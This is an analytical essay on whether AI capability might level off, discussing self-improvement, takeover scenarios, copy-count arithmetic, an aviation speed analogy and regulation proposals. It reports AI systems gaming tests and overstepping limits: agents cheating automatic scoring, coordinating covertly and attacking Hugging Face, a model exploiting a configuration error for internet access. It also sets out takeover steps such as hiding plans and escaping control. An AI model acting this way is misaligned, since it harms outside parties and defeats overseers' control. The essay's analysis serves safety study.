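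Anthropic has also published less subjective figures. Its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, although more code doesn't necessarily mean more discoveries. In April, the company compared research decisions by Claude Mythos Preview with those of human researchers, and the model did better 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. In company tests, leading models usually beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on optimisation problems, but often fail at complex debugging.

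This mixture suggests that AI could improve itself, but only in narrow ways. It might keep getting better at making programs run faster without getting much better at choosing research directions. Cunningham and colleagues show that AI research could then speed up without a similar speedup in the wider economy. But a narrow system could also discover a more general way of learning, and its progress would then spread to other kinds of work.

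Forecasts differ widely and concern different events. In a small METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth of effective computing (computing multiplied by software efficiency) would become three times as fast by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with a strong record in forecasting contests, gave 8%. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028. A system could do that without any lasting acceleration if each generation took as long to build as the last.

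### Would an AI system choose to improve itself?

Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that systems with almost any goal would try to improve themselves, even if nobody had asked them to, because doing so would help them achieve that goal. For example, better planning could help one system make more paper clips and another win more chess games.

Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, replies that many systems would have good reason to avoid it. Salib, a law professor, starts from the standard reasons for people to worry about advanced AI. A very capable system can have almost any goal, it may take resources or resist being switched off to achieve that goal, and nobody knows how to make sure that its goal is a safe one. A system that builds a more capable successor faces the same danger. (Salib talks about AI "fearing" its successors,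 but means only that it would act as if it did.)

In one of Salib's examples, a system that makes paper clips builds a more capable one to collect steel, and the new system takes apart the hardware that the old one runs on. Giving the new system the same goal may not help if the goal counts only the paper clips that a system makes itself, because the two would then compete for the same metal. Salib argues that even a system that rewrote its own code would have trouble making sure that the improved version still served its original purpose.

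Salib's conclusion depends on the order in which AI systems gain three abilities: improving themselves, recognising the danger, and making an improved system safe for the original one. A system that could improve itself might go ahead if it couldn't recognise the danger, but would wait if it recognised the danger and couldn't prevent it. Salib thinks the safer orders are much more likely, since roughly human-level intelligence is enough to understand the problem but hasn't been enough to solve it. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time around human level, at least if AI systems get to decide. Competition could push some of them to continue anyway, as it does with companies, but he argues that AI systems could cooperate more easily than people to prevent this.

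Omohundro and Salib both assume a system that pursues a lasting goal, but whether the system has reason to avoid being replaced depends on what that goal is. If its goal is only that the world contain more paper clips, it has no reason to avoid replacement by a better paper-clip maker with the same goal. It would avoid replacement only if it couldn't be confident that the successor shared that goal. A system whose goal requires its own survival would have a reason to avoid replacement whether or not the successor shared its goal. Salib's argument is therefore strongest if reliably passing on a goal remains difficult.

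We also can't infer much from the argument about whether the field will level off while people decide what to build. Claude already does research that contributes to its successors when Anthropic's staff ask it to. This doesn't show what a more capable system with long-term goals of its own would do, but a developer whose model refused could retrain it or use another one. To cause the plateau that Salib predicts, AI systems would have to obstruct research against their developers' wishes without being stopped. Systems able to do that would already be partly out of human control, even though they had stopped improving.

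## How much capability a takeover would need

In a takeover, AI systems gain control of the world's decisive resources, such as weapons, factories and computers, against human wishes. None of the three scenarios below needs capability to grow without limit. Two need systems far more capable than any person, but those systems could then stop improving. The third needs only systems about as capable as people, in very large numbers. A plateau at the level of a chess engine, a driverless car or an insect would rule out all three, though it wouldn't prevent other serious harm.

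### Three scenarios, step by step

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes how one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of a chapter of the book, sets out the steps an AI might take in a takeover. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI wouldn't need to be more intelligent than people to defeat them. *AI 2027* (2025) is a detailed fictional forecast about OpenBrain, an American company.

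| Scenario | Step | Capability needed | Is human level enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | The AI takes over its own improvement | Better AI research than its makers | No |
| Bostrom | It hides its plan and escapes control | Deception and long-term planning | Possibly |
| Bostrom | It acts openly and overcomes resistance | Key skills beyond the rest of civilisation combined | No |
| Karnofsky | Companies run huge numbers of copies | The skills of a good remote worker | Yes |
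| Karnofsky | The copies get money and a safe base | Business, persuasion and computer security | Yes, if they cooperate |
| Karnofsky | They build or seize enough weapons | Engineering and military planning | Yes, in large numbers |
| *AI 2027* | An AI secretly builds a successor loyal to itself | Better AI research than any person's | No |
| *AI 2027* | Officials give the successor more power | Useful advice and ordinary lobbying | Mostly |
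| *AI 2027* | Robots make people unnecessary, and the AI kills them | Engineering far beyond today's | Not within two years |

Bostrom lists six skills that would matter most to an AI attempting a takeover: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and making money. He counts a skill as a "superpower" only if the AI is substantially better at it than the rest of the world combined. A program that hacked better than any one person, but not better than all the world's security engineers working together, would not qualify. If capability leveled off at human level, an AI would never get far enough ahead for this kind of takeover. A plateau well above the level Bostrom requires would not prevent one.

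Bostrom also thinks human intelligence is already enough to take over much of the accessible universe, which seems to set a much lower requirement. However, he is describing a patient, perfectly coordinated agent with no opponents, so the capability needed for a takeover depends on how much resistance the AI meets.

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's first very capable systems don't take over. Agent-3, which writes software at superhuman speed, is often dishonest but isn't plotting against anyone. Its successor, Agent-4, does AI research better than any person and secretly works against the company, but OpenBrain's safety team finds signs of this. In one of the scenario's two endings, an oversight committee votes 6–4 to slow down, and researchers cut the links between copies of Agent-4, catch them telling contradictory lies and shut the system down. In the other, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4, which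 designs Agent-5 to serve its own interests. Agent-5 wins the government's trust, and factories are making a million robots a month by the end of 2028. In 2030 an AI created jointly by the American and Chinese systems kills almost everyone.

The scenario in which people lose control therefore depends on a system far beyond human level. If progress had stopped at Agent-4, the outcome would have depended more on whether people acted on the warning signs. The forecast's dates are also uncertain. In July 2025, its median estimate for one of the main steps, AI that can do all of a top company's programming, moved a year and a half later.

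Karnofsky assumes that AI systems want to overthrow humanity and would cooperate to do it, and asks only whether they would succeed. In his main scenario, companies run hundreds of millions of copies because doing so is profitable, and the copies gradually take on work throughout the economy, perhaps including control of robots and weapons. They mostly behave well while they wait for an opportunity. They then need a place where people can't switch them off, which human allies might provide. From there they could earn more money, run more copies and build up a military force.

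This story still works if AI capability levels off at human level, because the AI's advantage comes from the number of copies. It also doesn't require people to run many copies at the start. Karnofsky suggests that if companies kept human-level AI to a small share of the world's computers, a single system that escaped could rent more computers and copy itself. Whether people or the AI make the copies, each one must be able to plan and carry out many kinds of work.

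### How many copies could there be?

Training an AI system takes far more computing than running one copy of it. Karnofsky assumed that training the first human-level system would take 10^30 operations and that running it would take 10^14 operations a second. The computing used for training could therefore run one copy for

10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds,

or about 317 million years. It could equally run 317 million copies for one year. That is about 6% of the world's working-age population, which Karnofsky put at 5 billion, and more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces. If each copy took ten times as much computing to run, there would still be 32 million.

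Language models have since made it easier to compare the computing needed to train a model with the computing needed to run it. A common approximation is that training takes six operations per parameter for every token of training data, while running takes two operations per parameter for every token the model reads or writes. The number of parameters cancels out, so the computing used to train a model could run it on about three times as many tokens as were in its training data. A chart in *AI 2027* puts human thinking speed at 10 words a second, or roughly 13 tokens. One copy of a model running at that speed for a year would process about 420 million tokens.

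The table applies this to two model sizes, with the amounts of training data that Hoffmann and colleagues' advice implies.

| Estimate | Operations used in training | Copies it could run for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's human-level AI | 10^30 | 317 million |
| 10 trillion parameters, 292 trillion tokens | 1.8 × 10^28 | 2.1 million |
| 1 trillion parameters, 26.5 trillion tokens | 1.6 × 10^26 | 190,000 |

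By this approximation, a developer would need to train on about 44,000 trillion tokens to reach Karnofsky's figure, roughly 150 times Epoch's estimate of the usable stock of human text. Reinforcement learning could make up some of the shortfall.

These estimates leave out factors that could lower or raise them. A model may write thousands of tokens to solve a problem that a person solves at a glance, which would reduce the useful number of copies. But a developer has much more computing power than it uses in a single training run. If the final training of released models takes about a tenth of a company's research computing, as Epoch estimated for OpenAI in 2024, using all the research computing to run copies would raise the number of copies about tenfold. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain runs 250,000 copies of Agent-3 on 6% of its computing power. It later runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at about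 50 times human speed, which gives them as much thinking time as 15 million people.

The smallest figure in the table is about the size of a large technology company's workforce. That many skilled workers could do great damage if they worked together against everyone else, but humans would still vastly outnumber them. To outnumber humanity, they would have to get many more chips, which takes time and is hard to hide. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a reply to Karnofsky, argues that the economy probably couldn't find useful work for hundreds of millions of new AI workers in about a year, but still calls his conclusion plausible because a takeover probably wouldn't need so many.

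More importantly, progress since 2022 has been uneven. Karnofsky assumed that one system could do nearly everything a person could do at a computer. Current models can solve research-level mathematics problems, but METR found the models' designs for new AI tests useless. Making more copies doesn't fix this, because if one copy can't tell a good plan from a bad one, a million may all approve the same bad plan, just as several Waymo cars drove into the same closed freeway.

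### Why chess engines, cars and insect-like drones fall short

A chess engine fails at Karnofsky's first step because it can't do a remote worker's job. It can only choose chess moves, so it can't earn money, find an ally or prevent someone from switching it off. Running it a thousand times faster would only make it better at chess, and running a billion copies would only let it play a billion games at once.

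A driving system can control thousands of cars, which could block a city's roads or injure many people if the software failed or someone hacked it. But the system couldn't decide that it needed a warehouse, persuade somebody to rent one, or arrange for its own repairs. The money it earns goes to Waymo. A drone like Bee-Nav is even more limited because it can't choose any goal other than going home.

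These systems lack general planning, the ability to work out what a new goal requires and then do it, even when the steps involve unfamiliar kinds of work. Stockfish does plan, and it looks much further ahead than any person. But every future it considers is a chess position, so however fast or skilful at chess it becomes, it can never find in its search that someone might unplug the computer.

A system can also be useful in the physical world without much planning. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) imagines a house-tidying robot built from a huge number of simple rules, such as "if in the hallway, move north". It would reliably tidy the house, but nothing in its design would make it look for unusual ways to keep houses tidy or try to improve itself. An animal-like robot would be more flexible. A dog can open a door to get food and may avoid being caught, but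 it can't earn money or organise other dogs over several months.

Some narrow skills are more worrying because they can lead to others. Bostrom points out that an AI skilled only at AI research might be able to give itself social skills. In the discussion below *Superintelligence 8*, a reader imagines a program that can only trade shares but does it so well that it gains a large part of the world's wealth. Another reader replies that governments would close the stock markets long before that. The research AI is the more serious case because it could create a general planner, even though it isn't one itself. The trading program would need people to decide how to use its money.

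Language models are much closer than chess engines to meeting these requirements. They have some knowledge of most kinds of work and can plan software tasks that take people many hours. If AI levelled off at their current abilities, a great many systems with some general planning ability would remain in use.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The test measured how well the agents could find and exploit security weaknesses, and OpenAI had reduced some of their safeguards for it. Shivam reports in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* that OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. Instead, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board.

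The agents originally aimed to cheat on the test. Many treated their tasks as impossible and looked for ways around the automatic scoring. They shared what they found, divided large problems into smaller ones and gave one another work. One agent posted about 10% of the assignments made while it was active. In a sample of 30 agents' records, nine agents had received work that could be traced back to it.

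According to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026), the agents worked together on goals that none of them could have achieved alone. This supports one part of Karnofsky's argument, that harm can grow as more systems join in and divide the work, even if none of them becomes more capable. Testing one agent by itself may therefore not reveal what several hundred can do.

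The incident is much weaker evidence about takeover. The agents were trying to beat a test, and these accounts give no sign that lasting control over anything was a goal. They ran on OpenAI's computers, so they still depended on their developer to keep running. They also hadn't recruited human allies, acquired their own money or gained control of weapons. All of them came from one company, so the incident doesn't show whether systems from competing companies would cooperate.

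METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the attack as a coordinated hack that lasted several days. Ajeya Cotra, one of its three investigators, gave her personal view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She called the attack a major warning shot and thought it might be the last one people get. Calling it a major warning shot is well supported, since agents that were supposed to be isolated organised an attack on an outside company. Her view that it might be the last is a prediction. OpenAI later paused some of its training, which suggests that such warnings can at least change what a developer does.

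### Does intelligence bring power?

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist who reviewed Bostrom's book, questioned the assumption that much greater intelligence brings much greater power. Bostrom had compared an advanced AI's relation to a person with a person's relation to a mouse. Davis asked whether it might be more like an elephant's relation to a mouse, since elephants are far more intelligent than mice but don't control what mice do.

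Grace gives a reason this might be true of AI. A genius in the Stone Age might have spent all day getting a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the world. The American's advantage comes from other people's discoveries and a society that can use them. On this view, an AI slightly more intelligent than any person would add only a little to what society can already do. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it.

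Intelligence also makes a fairly modest difference to people's success. Grace cites estimates that someone with an IQ of 130 earns roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than someone of average IQ, which is a useful advantage but not enough to let them take over the economy.

These are good objections to the idea of a single clever system quickly overpowering everyone, but they are weaker against a large group of systems. AI can already read much of what people have written, and a hundred thousand cooperating copies could divide up a project as the Manhattan Project's staff did. Grace accepts that AI systems would probably be better than people at taking in information and coordinating. She argues that whether they could take over depends on how much thinking they do in total and how much of it they direct towards gaining power. A few systems as clever as von Neumann probably couldn't take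 over, while systems equal to a million human civilisations probably could.

Some tasks also have ceilings that would limit any AI. Grace doubts that even a very capable system could predict the weather much further ahead than people can, because small uncertainties grow too quickly. Political events may be hard to predict for similar reasons. But in a conflict, an AI would only have to do better than its opponents, not plan perfectly. KataGo, for example, beats most people despite its weakness.

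Her comparison with companies is harder to answer. A large company can do things no individual can, and it pursues profit in ways that sometimes conflict with other people's interests. If greater capability and different goals were enough for a takeover, companies should already have taken over. One reply is that companies consist of people, who can refuse orders, resign or tell the police. A company staffed by copies of one AI system might lack this check. Still, anyone who argues that AI would take over needs to explain why the usual checks would fail.

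### Physical and institutional obstacles

AI systems run on computers that people can switch off. They also need electricity, chips and repairs, and most cannot move physical objects themselves. Karnofsky argues that they could still pay or persuade people to help, or use robots and weapons that people had already put under their control. He compares these AI systems to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who could reach Earth only through the internet. Most governments would consider such a population dangerous if it wanted to defeat them.

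This answers the objection that AI has no body, but the physical work would still take time. Factories have to be built, and new weapons need testing however good their design is. Even in *AI 2027*, where superintelligent systems direct the construction, an autonomous robot economy would take about a year to double in size. Human-level systems would probably take longer, which would give people more time to notice. The AI could instead wait until people had built more robots for their own reasons.

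Laws and customs also make a takeover harder. AI systems generally don't own property, vote or hold office, and the money they earn goes to their owners. Grace thinks this would put them at a serious disadvantage, especially if people distrusted them. But people can give up these protections when doing so seems worthwhile. In *AI 2027*, officials give Agent-5 more authority because its advice is good and they are afraid of falling behind China, so it gains power within the government without having to defeat it.

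Competing AI systems might prevent any one of them from taking over. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* revises the assumptions of *AI 2027* by giving OpenBrain two strong rivals that are only a month behind. A project with such a small lead would find it harder to gain the advantage Bostrom describes. Karnofsky replies that a balance between companies wouldn't protect people if the companies' AI systems cooperated. In *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese systems cooperate despite having different goals.

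Real systems might not cooperate this way. Each would have to trust the others not to betray it, and a failed attempt could lead people to shut down systems that hadn't taken part. Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts they would be enough, since revolutions also tend to have warning signs and still surprise governments. This is a fair reason not to rely on warnings alone. But if capability stayed level for several years, people would have time to learn from failed attempts and improve their defences.

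None of these obstacles rules out Karnofsky's scenario, but they give AI systems more to overcome than his summary suggests, and they make a quick win by human-level systems much less likely. His argument is strongest in a world where people have already put large numbers of AI systems in charge of companies, computer networks and weapons.

### Harm without a takeover

A system that couldn't take over can still do harm if a person supplies the plan. An armed drone would only need to fly to the right place, because people would choose the target and decide when to attack. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain releases a cheaper version of Agent-3 after outside testers find that a modified copy can help amateurs design biological weapons. The danger comes from people who might steal the model, and it would remain even if the model never became more capable.

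An AI system can cause harm by accident, without any plan or goal of its own. Waymo's cars, for example, got in the way when they stopped in the street during San Francisco's power cut. A fault in software that controls a power station or a weapon could do far more damage. Narrow systems may increase this risk if they work well on ordinary days and people come to trust them in conditions where they fail.

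Limits on who may use a model can reduce misuse, and careful testing and backup systems can prevent some accidents. These protections don't depend on knowing whether AI could become superintelligent. Keeping a system narrow does more to prevent takeover, because a system that can't plan beyond its own job can't carry out the steps in any of the three scenarios.

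## Stopping short by choice

Airliners fly hardly any faster today than the jets of the late 1950s, although Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003. Engineers knew how to build faster airliners, but airlines couldn't fly them profitably. The AI researcher Colin Raffel suggests that language models could level off for the same reason. Other people want governments to limit AI progress for safety. In 2026, AI companies stopped some of their work after their agents broke into other organisations' computers. OpenAI resumed training within weeks and was selling a more capable model by November.

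### Why airliners stopped getting faster

Propeller airliners of the early 1950s cruised at a little over 300 miles per hour. The Boeing 707, which entered service in 1958, cruised at well over 500, and many people expected later aircraft to be faster still. *When will language models be good enough?* (Raffel, 2026) retells the programmer Maciej Cegłowski's account of how speeds leveled off instead. Boeing began developing the 747 around 1965 as a secondary project, while its main effort went into a supersonic airliner. Some sixty years later, most airliners still resemble the 747. Boeing's 787, which entered service in 2011, cruises at about the same speed as the 747 did, Mach 0.85 (85% of the speed of sound).

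Airliners cruise at Mach 0.85 because drag rises steeply just above that speed, as shock waves form around the aircraft. In 1977 Concorde flew from New York to London at Mach 2.02 in just under 3.5 hours, while the same trip now takes about 7, according to New Atlas' *Concorde's heir fires up its engine core*. Concorde burned 14 to 17 litres of fuel per passenger for every 100 kilometres, about four times as much as a modern airliner. On that route, it used roughly 650 litres more per passenger to save three and a half hours.

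Concorde also made a sonic boom, a loud bang that people heard all along its path. The United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, and many other countries did too, which left Concorde with little more than the Atlantic routes. Its developers had hoped to sell more than 100 aircraft, but only 14 entered commercial service. The two governments spent £654 million building 16 production aircraft and got back £278 million from the airlines, according to *Concorde History*. They gave the last five away for a token franc or pound, wrote off the development costs and subsidised the flights until 1984.

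The American and Soviet projects did worse. The US Senate cut funding for Boeing's supersonic airliner in March 1971, and Boeing cancelled it after eight years of work, while the Soviet Tu-144 made only 55 flights in service, according to Travel Radar.

British Airways and Air France announced Concorde's retirement in April 2003, blaming weak demand and rising maintenance costs (Los Angeles Times, *Economic Woes Bring End to Flights of Supersonic Jets*, 2003). British Airways told FlightGlobal that Airbus had forecast maintenance bills £40 million higher than the airlines expected. According to AIN (2003), neither airline had made any money from Concorde since it returned to service after the fatal 2000 crash.

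Airlines also turned down a much smaller increase in speed than Concorde's. In 2001 Boeing proposed the Sonic Cruiser, which would have flown just below the speed of sound and cut the time of long journeys by 15% to 20%. Airlines preferred lower fuel bills, so Boeing dropped the idea in 2002 and put much of the technology into the slower, more economical 787. Speed had levelled off, but airliners kept getting cheaper to run, quieter and safer.

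The decision may not be permanent. Boom Supersonic, an American company, is developing Overture, a Mach 1.7 airliner for 60 to 80 passengers, and hopes fares will be about the same as business class today. It has 130 orders and pre-orders, but Spider's Web's *Concorde nie doczeka się duchowego następcy. Będzie turbina dla centrów danych* (2026) notes that the airlines' commitments are conditional and that Overture has yet to fly. Scott Kirby, the head of United Airlines, one of Boom's customers, said in October that Overture would miss its 2029 target (EconoTimes, *United CEO Says Boom Supersonic’s Overture Will Miss Its 2029 Target*, 2026).

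Rolls-Royce left the project in 2022 and three other engine makers declined to join, so Boom is building its own engine. It first ran the engine's core on 21 November 2026. Boom will use the core in a power turbine for AI data centres before using it in an aircraft, because it hopes turbine sales will pay for the airliner.

The noise problem may be easier to solve than the cost. In 2025 Boom's test aircraft broke the sound barrier without an audible boom on the ground. At the right height and speed, the air bends the shock waves upwards before they reach anyone, but Overture could use this method only up to about Mach 1.3. In June 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration said that a complete ban was no longer appropriate, and it plans to change the rule by mid-2027, according to Blick's *Concorde-Erbe*.

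### Raffel's case for good-enough models

Raffel wonders whether language models will follow the same path. Scaling takes exponentially more money. Citing Epoch, he says training costs grow about fivefold a year, well above the 2.4-fold that Cottier and colleagues estimated. He suggests that at some point a better model may no longer be worth the money and energy it requires.

For many uses, current models may already be good enough. Raffel asks whether someone who wants a taco recipe needs a model that can solve research-level math problems. He also describes how the programmer Simon Willison asked Fable, one of Anthropic's most capable models, to fix a simple fault in a program's interface. Fable used a great deal of time and computing power to build its own system for running the program and taking screenshots, then changed two lines. Raffel thinks a weaker model with suitable tools would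 have done the job better.

Models that are good enough for a given use also keep getting cheaper to train. Raffel cites another Epoch estimate, that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, matching a model that takes $1 million of computing to train today would take about $125,000 of computing in two years. Raffel would rather see researchers shrink good models than build ever larger ones.

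OpenAI's pricing gives this some support. In November 2026 it released two models, GPT-6.2 Astra for demanding work and GPT-6.2 Sol for everyday use. Sol costs a quarter as much per token and nearly matches Astra on a coding benchmark, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026). Customers who only need what Sol can do have little reason to pay for Astra.

### Does more capability pay better than more speed?

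The value of faster flight has a limit that the value of AI capability may not have. Halving a seven-hour flight saves 3.5 hours, and halving it again saves 1.75. Any further increase in speed could save at most the remaining 1.75 hours, and the passenger would still have to get to the airport and wait to board. Each doubling of speed saves less time than the one before, while the fuel and engineering needed for it cost more.

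A more capable model can do work that an older one couldn't, partly because it is more reliable. Suppose a job has 20 steps and one uncorrected mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes the job only 36% of the time. At 99% per step it finishes 82% of the time, and at 99.9% it finishes 98% of the time. Someone asking for single answers would barely notice these improvements, but they determine whether a company can leave the job to the model.

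Better AI models can also be cheaper to use, unlike Concorde. OpenAI claims that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. These are the seller's own figures, and they leave out the cost of training, which is what worries Raffel. Still, customers may keep moving to more capable models because they cost less to use, even if they don't need all of the extra capability.

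Competition also raises capability, but only while more capability helps someone win. Air forces kept buying supersonic jets after airlines gave up on them, because a fighter has to match its opponents. But even fighters stopped getting faster. The American F-4 Phantom of the early 1960s could exceed Mach 2, while the newer F-35 reaches about Mach 1.6, because its designers cared more about stealth and sensors. In AI, more capability still seems to help, since a developer with a better model can win customers from its rivals, and a state with better hacking tools can break into more of its opponents' computers.

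So Raffel's comparison fits users better than developers. Most recipe requests, and probably much office work, could settle on small, cheap models, as most passengers settled on Mach 0.85. A few companies would still have reason to build better models for research, hard programming and security. Their progress could stop if that smaller market didn't earn enough to pay for the next training run. Investors would then cut off funding, as the Senate did for Boeing's supersonic airliner. They hadn't done so by November 2026, when OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

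### Three proposals for keeping AI narrow

Airliners stopped getting faster because of cost, without anyone planning it. People who want AI development to stop for safety have to decide what level of capability to stop at, and how to tell whether anyone has gone past it.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed thinking of advanced AI as a large collection of services rather than as general agents. Each service does a defined task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, with limited time and resources. Individual services could be far better than people at their tasks, and some could develop new services, so the collection could learn to do almost anything. AI could also speed up its own research without any single system having a lasting goal. Drexler was describing both how AI could develop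 and what people should aim for, and he didn't call for a ban.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, wants a legal limit on AI. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he defines the dangerous kind as AI that combines high intelligence, high generality and high autonomy. He would stop developers from building systems that combine all three at or above human level, but allow powerful systems that lack at least one. For example, a program that predicts protein shapes is highly capable but narrow, a driverless car acts on its own but only drives, and a chatbot can discuss almost anything but leaves people to act. His main tool is a cap on computing of 10^27 operations for training a model and 10^20 operations per second for running one. He would also make developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine the three qualities, and require more safety evidence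 for riskier systems.

In October 2025, the same institute published a much shorter *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the political strategist Steve Bannon.

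| Proposal | Allowed | Forbidden | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler | Services of any ability, each with a set task, budget and time limit | Nothing | Compare what each service does with its task and budget |
| Aguirre | Systems without the full combination of intelligence, generality and autonomy | Systems that combine all three at a high level | Count the computing and test the systems |
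| The 2025 statement | Everything short of superintelligence | Superintelligence, until both conditions hold | Not specified |

Aguirre's cap is the easiest of these to enforce, because only a few companies make the most advanced chips and a large data centre is hard to hide. A model with a trillion parameters, trained on as much data as Hoffmann and colleagues advised, would use about a sixth of the training cap. One with ten trillion parameters, trained by the same rule, would use about 18 times the cap.

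But better methods would weaken a fixed cap. If the computing needed for a given performance keeps halving every eight months, a developer could match that larger model under the cap in less than three years. Regulators would therefore have to keep lowering the cap, though it might also slow the discovery of better methods by limiting experiments. The limit on computing for running a system is also generous. It would be enough to run a million copies of a human-level system, by Karnofsky's estimate of what one needs. Much therefore depends on Aguirre's other rules, which require regulators to judge autonomy and generality. That is harder than counting operations, because a few lines of software can turn a chatbot into an agent by letting it run its own commands.

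The ban on supersonic flight over land had a similar weakness. It limited speed because speed caused the noise, and it became harder to defend once engineers found a way to fly faster than sound without anyone on the ground hearing it. It was at least easy to enforce, because people on the ground could hear when a plane broke it.

The statement defines superintelligence as a system that significantly outperforms all people at essentially all mental tasks. Regulators could be sure a system had crossed that line only by testing it once it was finished, when the ban would already have failed. They would need a lower warning level, such as Aguirre's cap or a test score, and could reasonably disagree about how low to set it. The statement leaves that decision to whoever writes the law, which may be why people with such different politics could all sign it.

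Drexler's services raise a different problem. Checking that one service stays within its budget is simple enough, but a company could connect thousands of them, passing each one's output to the next as its task. The combined system could then pursue a goal for months even if every service stayed within its budget.

### Will tools become agents?

All three proposals rely on people being content with less capable AI than they could build. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern argues that they won't be. He starts from Karnofsky's distinction between tools and agents. A tool works out the best action and shows it to a person, as Google Maps does with a route, while an agent works out the best action and carries it out. Karnofsky thought tools could be extremely useful and much safer than agents.

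Gwern argues on economic grounds that a person who has to approve every action becomes a bottleneck. If human checks take up half the time a trading program needs for each decision, a better program can at most double the speed, while a competitor who removes the checks has no such limit. People may eventually make the results worse as well. In chess tournaments that let players consult engines, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the engine to catch blunders. By around 2007, according to Gwern, players increasingly lost because of human mistakes, sometimes just a click on the wrong square.

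He also thinks agents will be more intelligent, because acting is a good way to learn. DeepMind's AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaZero, learned to play Go at a professional level by predicting moves in human games, but became superhuman only through self-play. In another of his examples, a program tries to learn to grip objects from recordings of random robot-arm movements. The recordings would contain hardly any successful grips, while a program that controlled the arm could try a movement, improve it and try again.

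Gwern adds a simple proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can choose to only give advice. He notes that this assumes the agent can learn when not to act. But the proof is about ability, not value for money. Concorde could also fly at subsonic speeds, yet it lost out to aircraft that could fly only at those speeds. Similarly, an agent that sometimes deletes a customer's files may be worth less than a tool that never touches them, even if the agent is much more capable.

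Drexler reaches the opposite conclusion in *Reframing Superintelligence*, which Gwern summarises as arguing that narrow tools will win economically despite the benefits of agency. A company usually wants a particular result, and a specialised service may deliver it more cheaply and be easier to test. If AI can quickly develop a new service for each new need, the company has less use for a general agent. Drexler doesn't claim that this makes agents harmless or impossible. In a later post, which *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes, he wrote that the importance of concerns about agents is "assumed, not debated".

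So far, developers have behaved as Gwern expected. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the If Anyone Builds It site, says that AI companies are trying to make their models act more like agents because it makes business sense and customers want it. The site argues against building superintelligence, but the companies' own advertising supports this claim. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* promotes the model for filling in forms, updating customer records and testing software, all of which involve acting on a computer.

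But most of these jobs are limited in the way Drexler had in mind. A customer asks for a tax form, and the work ends when the form is complete. The hard part is getting the agent to respect the limits. In a test that OpenAI designed after the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time when it faced a difficult or impossible task without its usual safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. This was OpenAI's own test, and a model may behave differently when the task or the setting changes.

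Even if Gwern is right that tools will keep turning into agents, those agents don't have to become general. Waymo's cars act without human approval but remain narrow, and the company would have reason to change that only if general abilities made the cars better or cheaper.

*Tools want to become agents* describes another way a tool could lose its limits. Suppose someone asks a very capable planning tool for the best way to reach a goal with the resources available. One of those resources is the tool itself, so the best plan may be to let it act. The person could refuse, but would get a worse plan. This problem would arise only for a tool with enough general planning ability to include itself among the resources. Stockfish and Google Maps lack that ability.

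### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI stopped work several times in 2026 because its agents had exceeded their limits. After the July attack, which reached Hugging Face and four other services (Fortune, 2026), it stopped running its most capable models on research jobs that could execute code. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the latest models it planned to release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it did smaller experiments. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling". Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, which sets out its safety rules.

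In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models again. It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company said Astra wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done, according to Mint's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

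Anthropic had similar trouble. It said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted cybersecurity tests with outside partners and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

| What stopped | For how long | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning for models due for release | Two weeks | OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September |
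| OpenAI's largest planned run | Until 28 August | OpenAI restarted it |
| OpenAI's training of its most capable models | 11 days in September | Training resumed on 1 October |
| The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | For good | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |
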